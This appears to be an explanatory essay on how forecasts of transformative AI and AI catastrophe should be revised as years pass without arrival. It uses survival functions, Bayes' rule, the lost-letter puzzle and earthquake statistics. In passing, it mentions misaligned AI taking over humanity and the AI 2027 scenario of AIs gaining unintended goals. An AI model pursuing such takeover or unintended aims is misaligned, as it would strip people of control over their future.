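# How to Revise Forecasts of AI Catastrophe as Years Pass without Transformative AI

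## What is being forecast and what counts as a year without it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, but people forecast it, partly because many of them think it could bring a catastrophe, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. A forecast of AI catastrophe usually has two parts: a spread of probabilities over possible arrival dates, and the probability of a catastrophe once transformative AI arrives.

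Suppose a forecaster published such a forecast a year ago, and the year has ended without transformative AI. That year can lower the probability of arrival by 2030 while raising the probability of arrival within the next five years. Whether the probability of catastrophe should change depends on more than how much time has passed, for instance on whether a later arrival would be safer. Before revising any of these probabilities, someone has to decide whether the year really did end without transformative AI, which is less obvious in December 2026 than it sounds.

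### The numbers in a forecast

"Arrival" means the first time AI meets whatever threshold the forecaster has chosen. Here is an invented arrival forecast, dated the end of 2026.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Survival function at year's end | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 72% | 20% |
| 2029 | 12% | 60% | 17% |
| 2030 | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 2031 | 10% | 40% | 20% |
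| Later (2045 on average) | 40% | | |

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that arrival has not happened by time t. It starts at 100% and drops each year by that year's unconditional chance of arrival. The hazard is the chance of arrival in the next short period (here, a year) given that it has not happened yet. For 2028, the hazard is the 18% unconditional chance of arrival that year divided by the 90% chance of no arrival through 2027, or 20%. In general, the hazard for year t is (S(t−1) − S(t)) / S(t−1).

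The hazard is easily confused with the plain chance of arrival in a given year. Seen from 2026, arrival in 2031 is little more than half as likely as arrival in 2028. Yet for either year, the chance of arrival is 20% if it has not happened by the start of that year.

A fixed-date probability is the probability that an event happens by a stated calendar date. A rolling-window probability is the probability that it happens within a set number of years from the date of the forecast. At the end of 2026, "by the end of 2028" and "within two years" cover the same period, and both probabilities are 28%. If 2027 passes without the event and the forecaster learns nothing else, the probability of arrival by the end of 2028 falls to 18/90, or 20%. The two-year window now covers 2028 and 2029, so its probability rises to 30/90, or 33%. A newspaper could truthfully report that the forecaster had become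 less worried by citing the first probability, or more worried by citing the second.

Three numbers can each summarize the distribution. The mode is the most likely year, 2028 in the table. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely, the end of 2030. The mean is the average of all the dates, weighted by probability, and is about 2035 because the late dates make it later. If the forecaster puts any probability on arrival never happening, there is no finite mean, which is a good reason to use the median.

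Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that transformative AI arrives, and it may depend on when that happens. If it were 20% at every date, the forecaster in the table would put a 12% probability (60% × 20%) on transformative AI arriving by the end of 2031 and leading to catastrophe. After a year without transformative AI, the forecaster updates the 60% by arithmetic alone and changes the 20% only if they have learned something about how arrival would go.

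Bayes' rule governs the learning. Take two rival hypotheses, A and B, and some new evidence E. In odds form the rule is:

odds of A against B after E = odds of A against B before E × P(E given A) / P(E given B)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Suppose A is the forecast in the table, which puts 10% on arrival in 2027, and B is a slower forecast that puts 2% on that year. If 2027 passes without arrival, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. Someone who started with even odds between the two should end with odds of 0.92 to 1, or a 48% probability for A.

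### Fixing the threshold

None of this works unless the forecaster has settled beforehand what would count as arrival. Imagine someone who raises the bar every time AI gets near it. Non-arrival was then certain under every hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the year teaches nothing. Someone who lowers the bar can declare arrival whenever it suits. Both habits exist. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes how AI researchers used to redraw the line between machine and human after each advance, as they did when programs beat people at chess and Go, whereas the leading AI companies have lately been trying to erase it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of a human mind.)

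Forecasters use widely different thresholds. In *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord sets the threshold for transformative AI at the point where AI is capable enough to bring civilisational changes. He gives three examples: AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if it had aims its makers did not intend), has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to be badly disrupted, so people want theirs to succeed before then.

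Ord's examples could occur years apart. A system able to overpower humanity might exist in one company's data centre while employment and growth figures still look ordinary. But a more precise test, such as the ability to replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs, would make the forecast depend on how hard the last few jobs are to automate, which may have little to do with the danger.

"Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, is a threshold of ability. Greenblatt (2024), in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, defined it as AI that strictly dominates top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much. The experts may use only the AI that was available by January 2023, because otherwise a human who handed all the work to an AI would count as the AI's equal. Read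 literally, the definition could remain unmet until long after AI had outclassed people at everything important, because some engineers in the computer chip supply chain have knowledge of one particular operation that no AI will have by default. Greenblatt now sets such narrow, job-specific experience aside.

Surveys of AI researchers ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", a term with more than one definition. Ord quotes a version in which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, also gives a version in which machines carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is much easier to meet, because machines need only match a typical human rather than a top expert, and only in most professions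 rather than at every task. The thresholds cannot all be ranked by difficulty, however, because "every task" includes physical work, which TED-AI leaves out.

Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In one 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to people treating three stages as one. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, it comes into wide use. Later still, its effects appear in productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

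Ord thinks forecasters should not give up on vague thresholds. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers in the valley can use the ideas of "inside the cloud" and "above the cloud" to plan, packing ropes for the first and cameras for the second. As they climb, the haze thickens so gradually that no one can say at which step they entered the cloud, but later they all agree that they are above it. The ideas are sound but least useful at the cloud's edge, and Ord judged in March 2026 that it was already debatable whether AGI had arrived.

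When AI is far from the threshold for being transformative, a year without transformative AI is easy to identify but carries little information, because nearly every hypothesis predicted non-arrival. Such years become informative close to the threshold, which is also where people start to disagree about whether AI has crossed it.

### Whether 2026 counts

AI in December 2026 is very capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, measures capability partly by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In METR's original results, time horizon doubled every four months. The November 2026 update adds much longer tasks and finds some abilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time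 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Within days of the release, OpenAI also proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. By OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it.

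AI also speeds up AI research. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Models still do some tasks poorly. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new evaluations but its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests may also overstate what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those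 in Google's.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in September that AGI had arrived. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" but called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when they asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it. Neither executive gave a definition. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, had set out standards in February and concluded that AGI had arrived. They proposed three tiers of evidence, which Johnson summarises for the University of California: basic literacy and conversation, then expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, then revolutionary discoveries. They argued that language models had already passed the first two and that few humans pass the third. Other researchers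 remain unpersuaded. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of the field, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet to learn.

AGI in the sense of Chen and colleagues has arrived, so a forecaster who used that threshold should stop counting years without it. 2026 is on course to be a year without TED-AI, because humans are still better at judging arguments and designing evaluations, which are cognitive tasks that people do remotely. High-level machine intelligence has not arrived on the strict wording, and almost certainly not on the loose one, given how many professions involve physical work. Of Ord's three examples, mass unemployability has plainly not happened, and METR's doubling applies to AI progress at a single company, which is far short of a doubling of technological progress worldwide. The takeover example is the hardest to judge, because nobody can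 test it directly without risking a takeover.

Outsiders may also learn of an arrival late. METR's staff had unusually deep access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. If the threshold is the moment a capability first exists, "no arrival in 2026" means only that nobody outside has heard of one. A careful forecaster writes down in advance which stage counts and who will judge it. A year without arrival can still be dangerous, since AI that falls short of every threshold above could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

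### What one year can reveal about a forecast

Even with a firm threshold, a single year is weak evidence about whether a forecast was good. The best-known case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass humans. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later.

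AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when drafting of AI 2027 began in January 2024. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and that of a co-author, Eli Lifland, was 2031. The team kept the story's original dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing them all would have been a nuisance. Scott Alexander, another co-author, explained this at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of events moving that fast or faster. The story's finer details were less likely still. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs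 in the story end up with.

Much of the press nevertheless reported a prediction for 2027. When Kokotajlo's group published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared its output with the old mode and announced a delay. The group complained, with reason, that these were two different kinds of number. The forecaster in the table above has a mode of 2028 and a median at the end of 2030. A reporter who quoted the mode one year and the median the next could announce a slip of two years or more, even if the forecaster had not changed any probabilities. Kokotajlo's median did move later over those months, from 2028 to December 2030, though the group's forecasts moved earlier again during 2026.

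Ord expects trouble when 2027 ends, because most people treat a named year as the date after which they can start complaining. But passing even the most likely year can be only weak evidence against a forecast. Kokotajlo's distribution for TED-AI, as Ord's Forethought essay reported it in early 2026, peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 10th to 90th percentile range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Suppose a sceptic gave a 5% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. If 2028 ends without TED-AI, the likelihood ratio between Kokotajlo's forecast and the sceptic's is 0.73/0.95, or 0.77, so someone who began by giving 50% to each should still give Kokotajlo's 43%. If TED-AI does arrive by then, the ratio is 0.27/0.05, or 5.4, and the same person should give Kokotajlo's forecast 84%.

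## Conditioning the forecast on years without arrival

The forecaster with the invented table gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027. If that year ends without it, and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the forecaster removes those 10 points. The remaining probabilities add up to 90%, so the forecaster divides each of them by 0.9 to bring the total back to 100%. If 2028 also passes without transformative AI, the forecaster repeats both steps.

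| Year of arrival | At the end of 2026 | After 2027 passes (rounded) | After 2028 passes (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | – | – |
| 2028 | 18% | 20% | – |
| 2029 | 12% | 13% | 17% |
| 2030 | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| 2031 | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| Later | 40% | 44% | 56% |

Statisticians call this conditioning. *Belief revision as probability elimination*, a tutorial on Bayes' rule, describes it as discarding the probability that the evidence rules out and scaling up the rest until it totals 1 again. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if each possible arrival year is a separate hypothesis. A 2027 without arrival rules out the 2027 hypothesis but has probability 1 under every later date. The likelihood ratio between any two later dates is therefore 1, and their odds don't change. Arrival in 2028 is still one and a half times as likely as arrival in 2029, as it was before 2027 passed.

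The chance for 2028 has risen from 18% to 20% because an earlier possible arrival date has passed without transformative AI. The forecaster has found no new reason to expect it in 2028, and the chance of "later" has risen in the same proportion, so the increase does not reward the forecaster for being wrong.

### Where the median goes

The survival function gives a general rule. If arrival has not happened by time t, the probability that it still will not have happened by a later time u is S(u)/S(t). The new median, m, is the time at which this probability is one half:

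S(m) = S(t)/2

In the example, S(t) is 90% at the end of 2027, so the new median is the date at which the original survival function reaches 45%. That function is 50% at the end of 2030 and 40% at the end of 2031. If arrival is equally likely throughout 2031, the year without arrival has moved the median six months, from the end of 2030 to the middle of 2031.

Without other new evidence, the median date cannot move earlier. The new median is the date at which the original survival function equals S(t)/2. Since S(t) is at most 1, S(t)/2 is at most one half, and because the survival function never rises, it cannot reach S(t)/2 before it reaches one half. The same argument applies to every other percentile. For example, the 10th percentile moves to the date at which the original survival function equals 0.9 × S(t).

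The probability of arrival by a fixed date T cannot rise either. It starts at 1 − S(T) and becomes 1 − S(T)/S(t) if there has been no arrival by t. Since S(t) is at most 1, dividing by it cannot make S(T) smaller. In the example, the probability of arrival by the end of 2031 falls from 60% to 56% after one year and to 44% after two. It would stay the same only if the forecaster had assigned zero probability to arrival in the elapsed years or had been certain of arrival by T.

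This is a useful check on other people's forecasts, because anyone whose median moves earlier must have learned something besides the fact that AI has not arrived. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. This milestone is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Three months without an automated coder could only have pushed the date later, so other news must account for the whole shift.

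The median has half of the forecast's probability on each side. A year without arrival removes that year's probability, p, from the early side, so the median must move later until p/2 has passed from the late side to the early side. The shift in years is therefore roughly p/2 divided by the probability per year around the median. For 2027, p/2 is 5 points and the probability around the median is 10 points a year, so the median moves about half a year later.

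If 2028 passes without arrival, the median moves further. That year carried 18 points in the original forecast, so the median has to move past 9 of the points that lay after it. Five of them come from the second half of 2031, and the other four from the thin tail after it. If the tail holds 2 points a year at first, the median moves to the end of 2033, two and a half years later than before, after only one year of waiting. With some shapes of forecast, the median keeps moving later like this year after year.

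### The letter that may not be in the desk

As a search continues without success, the chance of ever succeeding can fall while the chance of succeeding on the next try rises. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) studies this pattern with a puzzle about a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. You open the drawers one at a time, and the first few are empty. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk, and that it is in the next drawer?

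Write n for the number of drawers, i for the number already opened, and L0 for the starting probability that the letter is in the desk. If the letter is there, the chance of missing it in the first i drawers is (n − i)/n. If it is elsewhere, missing it is certain. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that it is in the desk after i empty drawers:

L = (n − i)L0 / (n − iL0)

The n − i unopened drawers share this probability equally, so the chance for the next drawer is:

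S = L0 / (n − iL0)

(This S is unrelated to the survival function S(t).)

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

A pre-college student in Jerusalem got the same numbers without algebra by treating the letter as equally likely to be in any of ten places: the eight drawers and two imaginary spots elsewhere. Each empty drawer removes one place. After four empty drawers, six places are left, and four of them are in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk is therefore four in six, or 67%, and the chance that it is in the next drawer is one in six, or 17%. The shortcut works because the remaining places stay equally likely. Falk and colleagues warn that it fails in puzzles such as Monty Hall, where a game-show host who knows the answer chooses which door to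 open.

Both numbers can matter to the same person. Raphael Falk, a geneticist, was told that his dean might telephone between ten and eleven one morning. He spent the hour putting bottles of fruit flies to sleep to inspect them, knowing that an interruption would let them wake up and fly away. By half past ten he had rightly become both less confident that the dean would call at all and more nervous about starting another bottle.

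The chance for the next drawer also rises faster than most people's hopes, because the forecast starts by giving every drawer an equal chance. In Graham Greene's Doctor Fischer, six guests are invited to pull crackers from a barrel, and one cracker may hold a bomb. Mrs Montgomery rushes to go first because she believes the odds will only get worse. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of the crackers holds a bomb. The first guest then has a 1 in 12 chance of setting it off, and the last guest has a 1 in 7 chance if the other five have survived. But the bomb may go off before the last guest has to pull, so before anyone starts, all six places in the queue carry the same 1 in 12 risk. Mrs Montgomery gains nothing by hurrying. Similarly, a forecast can give every year the same chance of arrival as seen from today, and still imply that the chance for the next year rises with each year that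 passes without arrival.

Two features of the puzzle matter when the drawers stand for years. The first is doubt about whether there is a letter at all. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts hides a pearl. With L0 at 100%, he stays certain however many busts turn out to be empty, and the chance that the next one holds the pearl rises until it reaches 100% at the last bust. Similarly, someone certain of transformative AI by the end of 2066 would have to be certain at the end of 2065, if it had not yet arrived, that it would come within twelve months. Most people would give up on the forecast long before then, which suggests that they were never certain.

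The other is that each failed search rules out a drawer. Falk and colleagues also imagine an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched, so she picks from all eight every time. After seven failures, she should put 61% on the letter being in the desk, down from 80%, and 8% on finding it at the next attempt, down from 10%. Anyone who thinks AI, if it is possible at all, has the same chance of arriving each year should revise their forecast in the same way. In an evenly spread forecast, the chance of arrival next year rises only because the forecaster assumes that the possible arrival dates run out by a deadline.

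A company could build transformative AI in private, so a year without news of its arrival doesn't prove that it hasn't arrived. Suppose the forecast gave 2027 a 10% chance of arrival, and outsiders had an 80% chance of hearing about such an arrival by the end of the year. If they hear nothing, the forecaster removes only 8 of those 10 percentage points and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.92 instead of 0.9. The chance that transformative AI already exists is then about 2%, and the chance for 2028 is slightly below 20%.

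### Forty years of drawers

Suppose a forecaster spreads an 80% chance of transformative AI evenly over the forty years from 2027 to 2066, or 2% a year. The other 20% is the never-share, the probability that transformative AI never arrives or arrives only after 2066. For simplicity, this example treats the whole 20% as "never". The desk formulas apply with n = 40.

| End of | Arrival by 2066 | Arrival next year | Arrival within ten years | Median |
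|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 80% | 2% | 20% | End of 2051 |
| 2036 | 75% | 2.5% | 25% | End of 2056 |
| 2046 | 67% | 3.3% | 33% | End of 2061 |
| 2056 | 50% | 5% | 50% | End of 2066 |

After ten years without arrival, the probability that transformative AI arrives by 2066 has fallen by only 5 percentage points, and after twenty years it has fallen by 13. The probability that it never arrives has risen by the same amounts. Most of the fall comes late, and at the end of 2065, with one year left, the probability of arrival by 2066 is down to 9%.

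*An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, an online discussion from 2011, began with someone who expected the chance of an AI takeoff "within ten years" to rise every decade as technology improved, and who wondered when it should start to fall if no takeoff came. In the table, the ten-year probability on the evenly spread forecast rises until the end of 2056, when it reaches 50%. It then drops quickly, to 33% at the end of 2061, because the ten-year window runs past the deadline. The probability of arrival by 2066 has no such turning point and falls from the first year.

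The writer Gwern, who later put the chapter on the desk problem online, replied with a calculation of his own. Someone who in 2000 thought AI 90% likely to arrive within the century, with the probability spread evenly over those years, should still be at 89% in 2011 if AI had not arrived, 82% in 2050, and 47% in 2090. Gwern thought this answered a common way of scoffing at AI forecasts, which is to point out that people in the last century expected AI by dates that have passed, and to call it pathetic that anyone still believes in it. Unless the believers were very confident that AI would arrive early, the missed dates should have lowered their confidence only slightly.

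That condition matters a lot, as other calculations in the same discussion show. The four forecasts below all start in 2000 with a 90% chance that AI will eventually arrive and an average arrival date of 2050 if it does. They differ only in how they spread the probability around that date.

| Shape of the forecast | AI still to come, if none by 2011 | If none by 2050 | If none by 2070 | If none by 2099 |
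|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over the century | 89% | 82% | 73% | 8% |
| One breakthrough, with a constant hazard | 88% | 77% | 69% | 55% |
| Five such breakthroughs in a row | 90% | 80% | 61% | 22% |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years | 90% | 82% | 17% | 0.03% |

The forecaster's choice of distribution hardly matters for the first fifty years. After that, the forecast based on a bell curve falls sharply, because it put nearly all its probability between 2030 and 2070, and those years have passed without transformative AI. The forecast based on a single breakthrough falls far less, because the breakthrough could come in any year.

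So I would accept Gwern's reply as a defense of anyone who spread their probability over a wide range of years, but not of someone who named a narrow range that has since passed.

### Kokotajlo's forecast, term by term

Real forecasts spread probability less evenly than one that gives forty years equal weight. Ord took Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for TED-AI, the threshold at which AI dominates top human experts, and divided it by US presidential term. The middle column below gives the figures Ord reported for Forethought. The last column shows the result of removing the current term and dividing the rest by 0.72, as Kokotajlo would have to do if TED-AI had not arrived by January 2029 and there were no other news.

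| Period of arrival | Early 2026 | January 2029, if no arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | – |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| Following term, to January 2037 | 13% | 18% |
| Later | 24% | 33% |

The new median is the date at which the original survival function falls to 36%, half of 72%. The function is at 37% in January 2033 and falls another 13 points over the following four-year term. If it falls evenly, it reaches 36% within a few months. Non-arrival alone therefore moves the median from 2030 to about early 2033.

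In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median was about four years away, and after three years without transformative AI, in January 2029, it would again be about four years away. The probability of arrival by January 2033 would have dropped from 63% to 49%, and the probability of a wait beyond January 2037 would have risen from 24% to 33%. A critic could fairly say that AI was always four years off, but would be mistaken to say that Kokotajlo had refused to learn from those three years. A forecaster who kept the median at 2030 for consistency would be ignoring the evidence.

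Kokotajlo's actual forecast in January 2029 will reflect much more than the passage of time. His group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, already moved its dates slightly earlier. It also clarified that all the group's forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as technically feasible. Some members had already been forecasting on that basis, although their published notes implied an allowance for slowdowns. If a government held AI development back for two years, it would therefore be a mistake to delete all the probability such a forecast had assigned to those years.

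### Why people get the sums wrong

Falk and colleagues gave the desk problem to 61 students in Massachusetts, 36 of them psychology undergraduates and the rest in their last years of high school. They also used a version in which a tourist reaches a bus stop at 11:30 p.m., knowing that 60% of the city's routes still run and that a running bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. Each student answered one desk problem and one bus problem. They gave numbers for one and, for the other, said only whether the probability had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. The two problems also differed in scope, with one covering the whole search or wait and the other only the next drawer or the next five minutes.

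Thirty-five of the 61 saw that the long-run probability falls, but only 27 saw that the short-run probability rises, and only 12 got both directions right. Nobody gave a correct set of numbers. In an earlier pilot with 42 law students in Jerusalem, a similar share (8 students) got both directions right.

Two errors accounted for 81 of the 122 answer sheets. Some students held the long-run probability constant. One wrote that the probability of the letter being in the desk "is 80%, and that's it!", which implies that after seven empty drawers the eighth has an 80% chance of holding the letter. Other students held the chance per drawer constant at 10%. They subtracted 10 percentage points for each empty drawer without rescaling the remaining probabilities, so their probability that the letter was in the desk fell from 80% to 70% after one drawer and to 10% after seven.

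Forecasters can easily carry both habits over to AI. After twenty years without arrival, the right probability of arrival by 2066 in the forty-year forecast is 67%. A forecaster who treats the original figure as fixed would still report 80%, and one who subtracts 2 points a year would report 40%.

Falk and colleagues suspect that the students thought of the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, when it described what the searcher knew. Statistics lessons may have made this worse. The students had all learned that coin tosses are independent, so a run of heads does not make tails more likely. Several wrongly applied this to the drawers, citing lotteries or the sexes of babies to explain why empty ones should change nothing. The drawers are not independent, because at most one of them can hold the letter.

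A new version of the problem makes the missing 20% visible. The letter is certainly in one of ten drawers, but two of them are locked and can't be searched. The calculations are the same as before. Of 54 students, 18 solved this version. In a second survey, of 109 students in Jerusalem, 48 got the long-run numbers right and 73 got the short-run numbers right.

Right afterwards, the same students tried the bus problem. None of the 54 solved it, and none of the 109 did. The researchers attribute this to a difference between the problems: locked drawers are just more drawers, but the 40% doubt about the bus is about whether the route runs at all, which imagining extra minutes after midnight doesn't explain. The samples were small and the students had nothing at stake, so people who forecast for a living may do better. But *Waiting for the bus* (Teigen and Keren, 2007) found a similar error across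 16 versions of a related problem. In that problem, a bus leaves early on 10% of days and more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. Only the two 10% cases are left, so his chance of catching it is 50%, yet most people answered 10% or 90%.

Transformative AI is more like the bus example than the desk example, because much of the doubt is about whether such AI is possible at all. The locked drawers still work here if a forecaster adds ten imaginary years to the forty real ones, each with the same 2% probability, to represent the 20% chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive within the forty years. After twenty years without arrival, thirty years remain and twenty of them are real, so the chance of arrival in those twenty years is 20/30, or about 67%.

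## Judging whether a long wait means a longer wait to come

A year without arrival can shorten the remaining wait, even though it can't move the median to an earlier date. In the forecast that spreads an 80% chance evenly over forty years, ten years without transformative AI move the median only five years later, so the remaining wait shrinks from 25 years to 20. In Kokotajlo's forecast, after three years without TED-AI, the remaining wait would still be about four years. Under some other forecasts, people who have already waited a long time should expect to wait even longer.

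The hazard is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived already. As years pass without it, the expected remaining wait shrinks if the hazard keeps rising, stays the same if the hazard is constant, and grows if the hazard keeps falling.

### Always ten years away

The three forecasts below all start with a median of ten years. The rising hazard comes from a Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model how long parts last. Its shape parameter is 2, so the hazard rises in a straight line from zero. The constant hazard comes from an exponential distribution, which also describes radioactive decay.

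| | Rising hazard | Constant hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival function S(t) | 2^(−(t/10)²) | 2^(−t/10) | 1/(1 + t/10) |
| Hazard at the start | 0% a year | 6.9% a year | 10% a year |
| Hazard after 10 years | 13.9% a year | 6.9% a year | 5% a year |
| Median remaining wait after 10 years | 4.1 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Median remaining wait after 20 years | 2.4 years | 10 years | 30 years |
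| Chance of arrival in years 11–20, if none by year 10 | 88% | 50% | 33% |

After ten years without arrival, the survival function is 1/2 in every column, so the new median is the date at which it reaches 1/4. That date is 14.1 years from the start with the rising hazard, 20 with the constant one and 30 with the falling one, so the median wait from year ten is 4.1, 10 or 20 years.

A forecaster can be right to keep saying that a technology is ten years away, though people joke about such forecasts. If she knows that the hazard is constant at 6.9% a year, her median forecast in 2026 should be ten years away, and it should still be ten years away in 2036 and 2046 if the technology hasn't arrived. Similarly, an atom with a half-life of ten years that has survived a decade still has a 50% chance of decaying in the next one.

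Fixed-date probabilities distinguish this forecaster from one who is refusing to learn. At the end of 2026, a constant hazard with a median of ten years implies a 75% chance of arrival by the end of 2046. After ten years without arrival, that probability should have fallen to 50%. Someone who repeats "ten years away" and still gives 75% for 2046 has made a mistake.

Few real forecasts have a hazard that only rises or only falls. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures, if TED-AI had still not arrived, the chance of it arriving within the next four years would fall from 49% in January 2029 to 35% in January 2033, when the median arrival date would be more than four years away. Someone with this forecast should expect the remaining wait to lengthen if the 2030s begin without TED-AI.

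### What seismologists found

Seismologists have argued about the same question for decades. In 1989, Davis, Jackson and Kagan found that a longer time since the last earthquake can mean a longer expected time until the next. They assumed that the gaps between earthquakes follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve in the logarithm of time. One might expect a long quiet spell to mean that the next earthquake is close, because stress builds up on a fault until the rock gives way.

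The expected wait in their analysis grew partly because they didn't know how long the typical gap was. Corral (2018) explains in *Time-Decreasing Hazard and Increasing Time until the Next Earthquake* that the wait grew because they re-estimated the distribution as the current gap lengthened. An unfinished gap is evidence about how long gaps tend to be.

In *The Paradox of the Expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, Sornette and Knopoff worked out how the mean remaining wait changes as time passes, for a range of distributions whose parameters are known. The mean remaining wait is the area under the survival function from now on, divided by the function's present height. They found that its long-run behavior depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how fast the probability of very long gaps dies away. The wait eventually shrinks if the tail falls faster than an exponential, and eventually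 grows if it falls more slowly.

| Distribution of the gaps | Expected wait soon after an earthquake | Expected wait long after |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread up to a maximum | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Weibull, shape above 1 | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Exponential | Constant | Constant |
| Weibull, shape below 1 | Grows | Grows |
| Lognormal | Shrinks | Grows |
| Power law with a maximum | Grows | Shrinks |

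The lognormal row is the closest to Kokotajlo's forecast. Under a lognormal distribution, there is almost no chance of an earthquake right after the last one, so at first each day of waiting shortens the expected remaining wait by nearly a full day. The same is true of AI while it is far from the threshold. Nobody expected transformative AI in 1957, so when that year ended without it, the expected date barely changed and the remaining wait was about a year shorter. Once the wait for an earthquake is about as long as a typical gap, each further day without one makes the expected remaining wait longer.

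The bottom row should concern anyone whose forecast has a deadline. Under a power law, the chance of a gap longer than t falls very slowly, as a power of t, so the expected remaining wait grows as time passes. If the forecaster adds a maximum gap, the expected wait starts to shrink as the maximum approaches. Sornette and Knopoff point out that no finite record can establish such a maximum, because the next gap might exceed it. The forty-year AI forecast has the same weakness, because the passage of time is no evidence for its 2066 deadline.

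Even with an exponential distribution, the expected wait grows as time passes if the forecaster has to estimate the average gap between earthquakes. Sornette and Knopoff's estimate adds up all the gaps, including the unfinished one, and divides by the number of gaps. Suppose a region has had four complete gaps totalling 40 years. Ten years after the last earthquake, the estimated average is 50/5, or 10 years. After twenty years, it is 60/5, or 12 years. The risk of an earthquake may not have fallen, but the seismologist has learned that earthquakes there are probably rarer than they seemed.

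Corral measured the hazard and the expected wait directly in two worldwide earthquake catalogues and in regional ones from places such as Southern California, Japan and the British Isles, covering areas from about 18 kilometres across to the whole globe. The hazard fell with time since the last earthquake, and the expected wait grew. For example, earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more happen about six times a year worldwide. A few days after one, the expected wait for the next is about 2 months. After two quiet months it is another 2.2 months, and after a quiet year it would be another 2.4.

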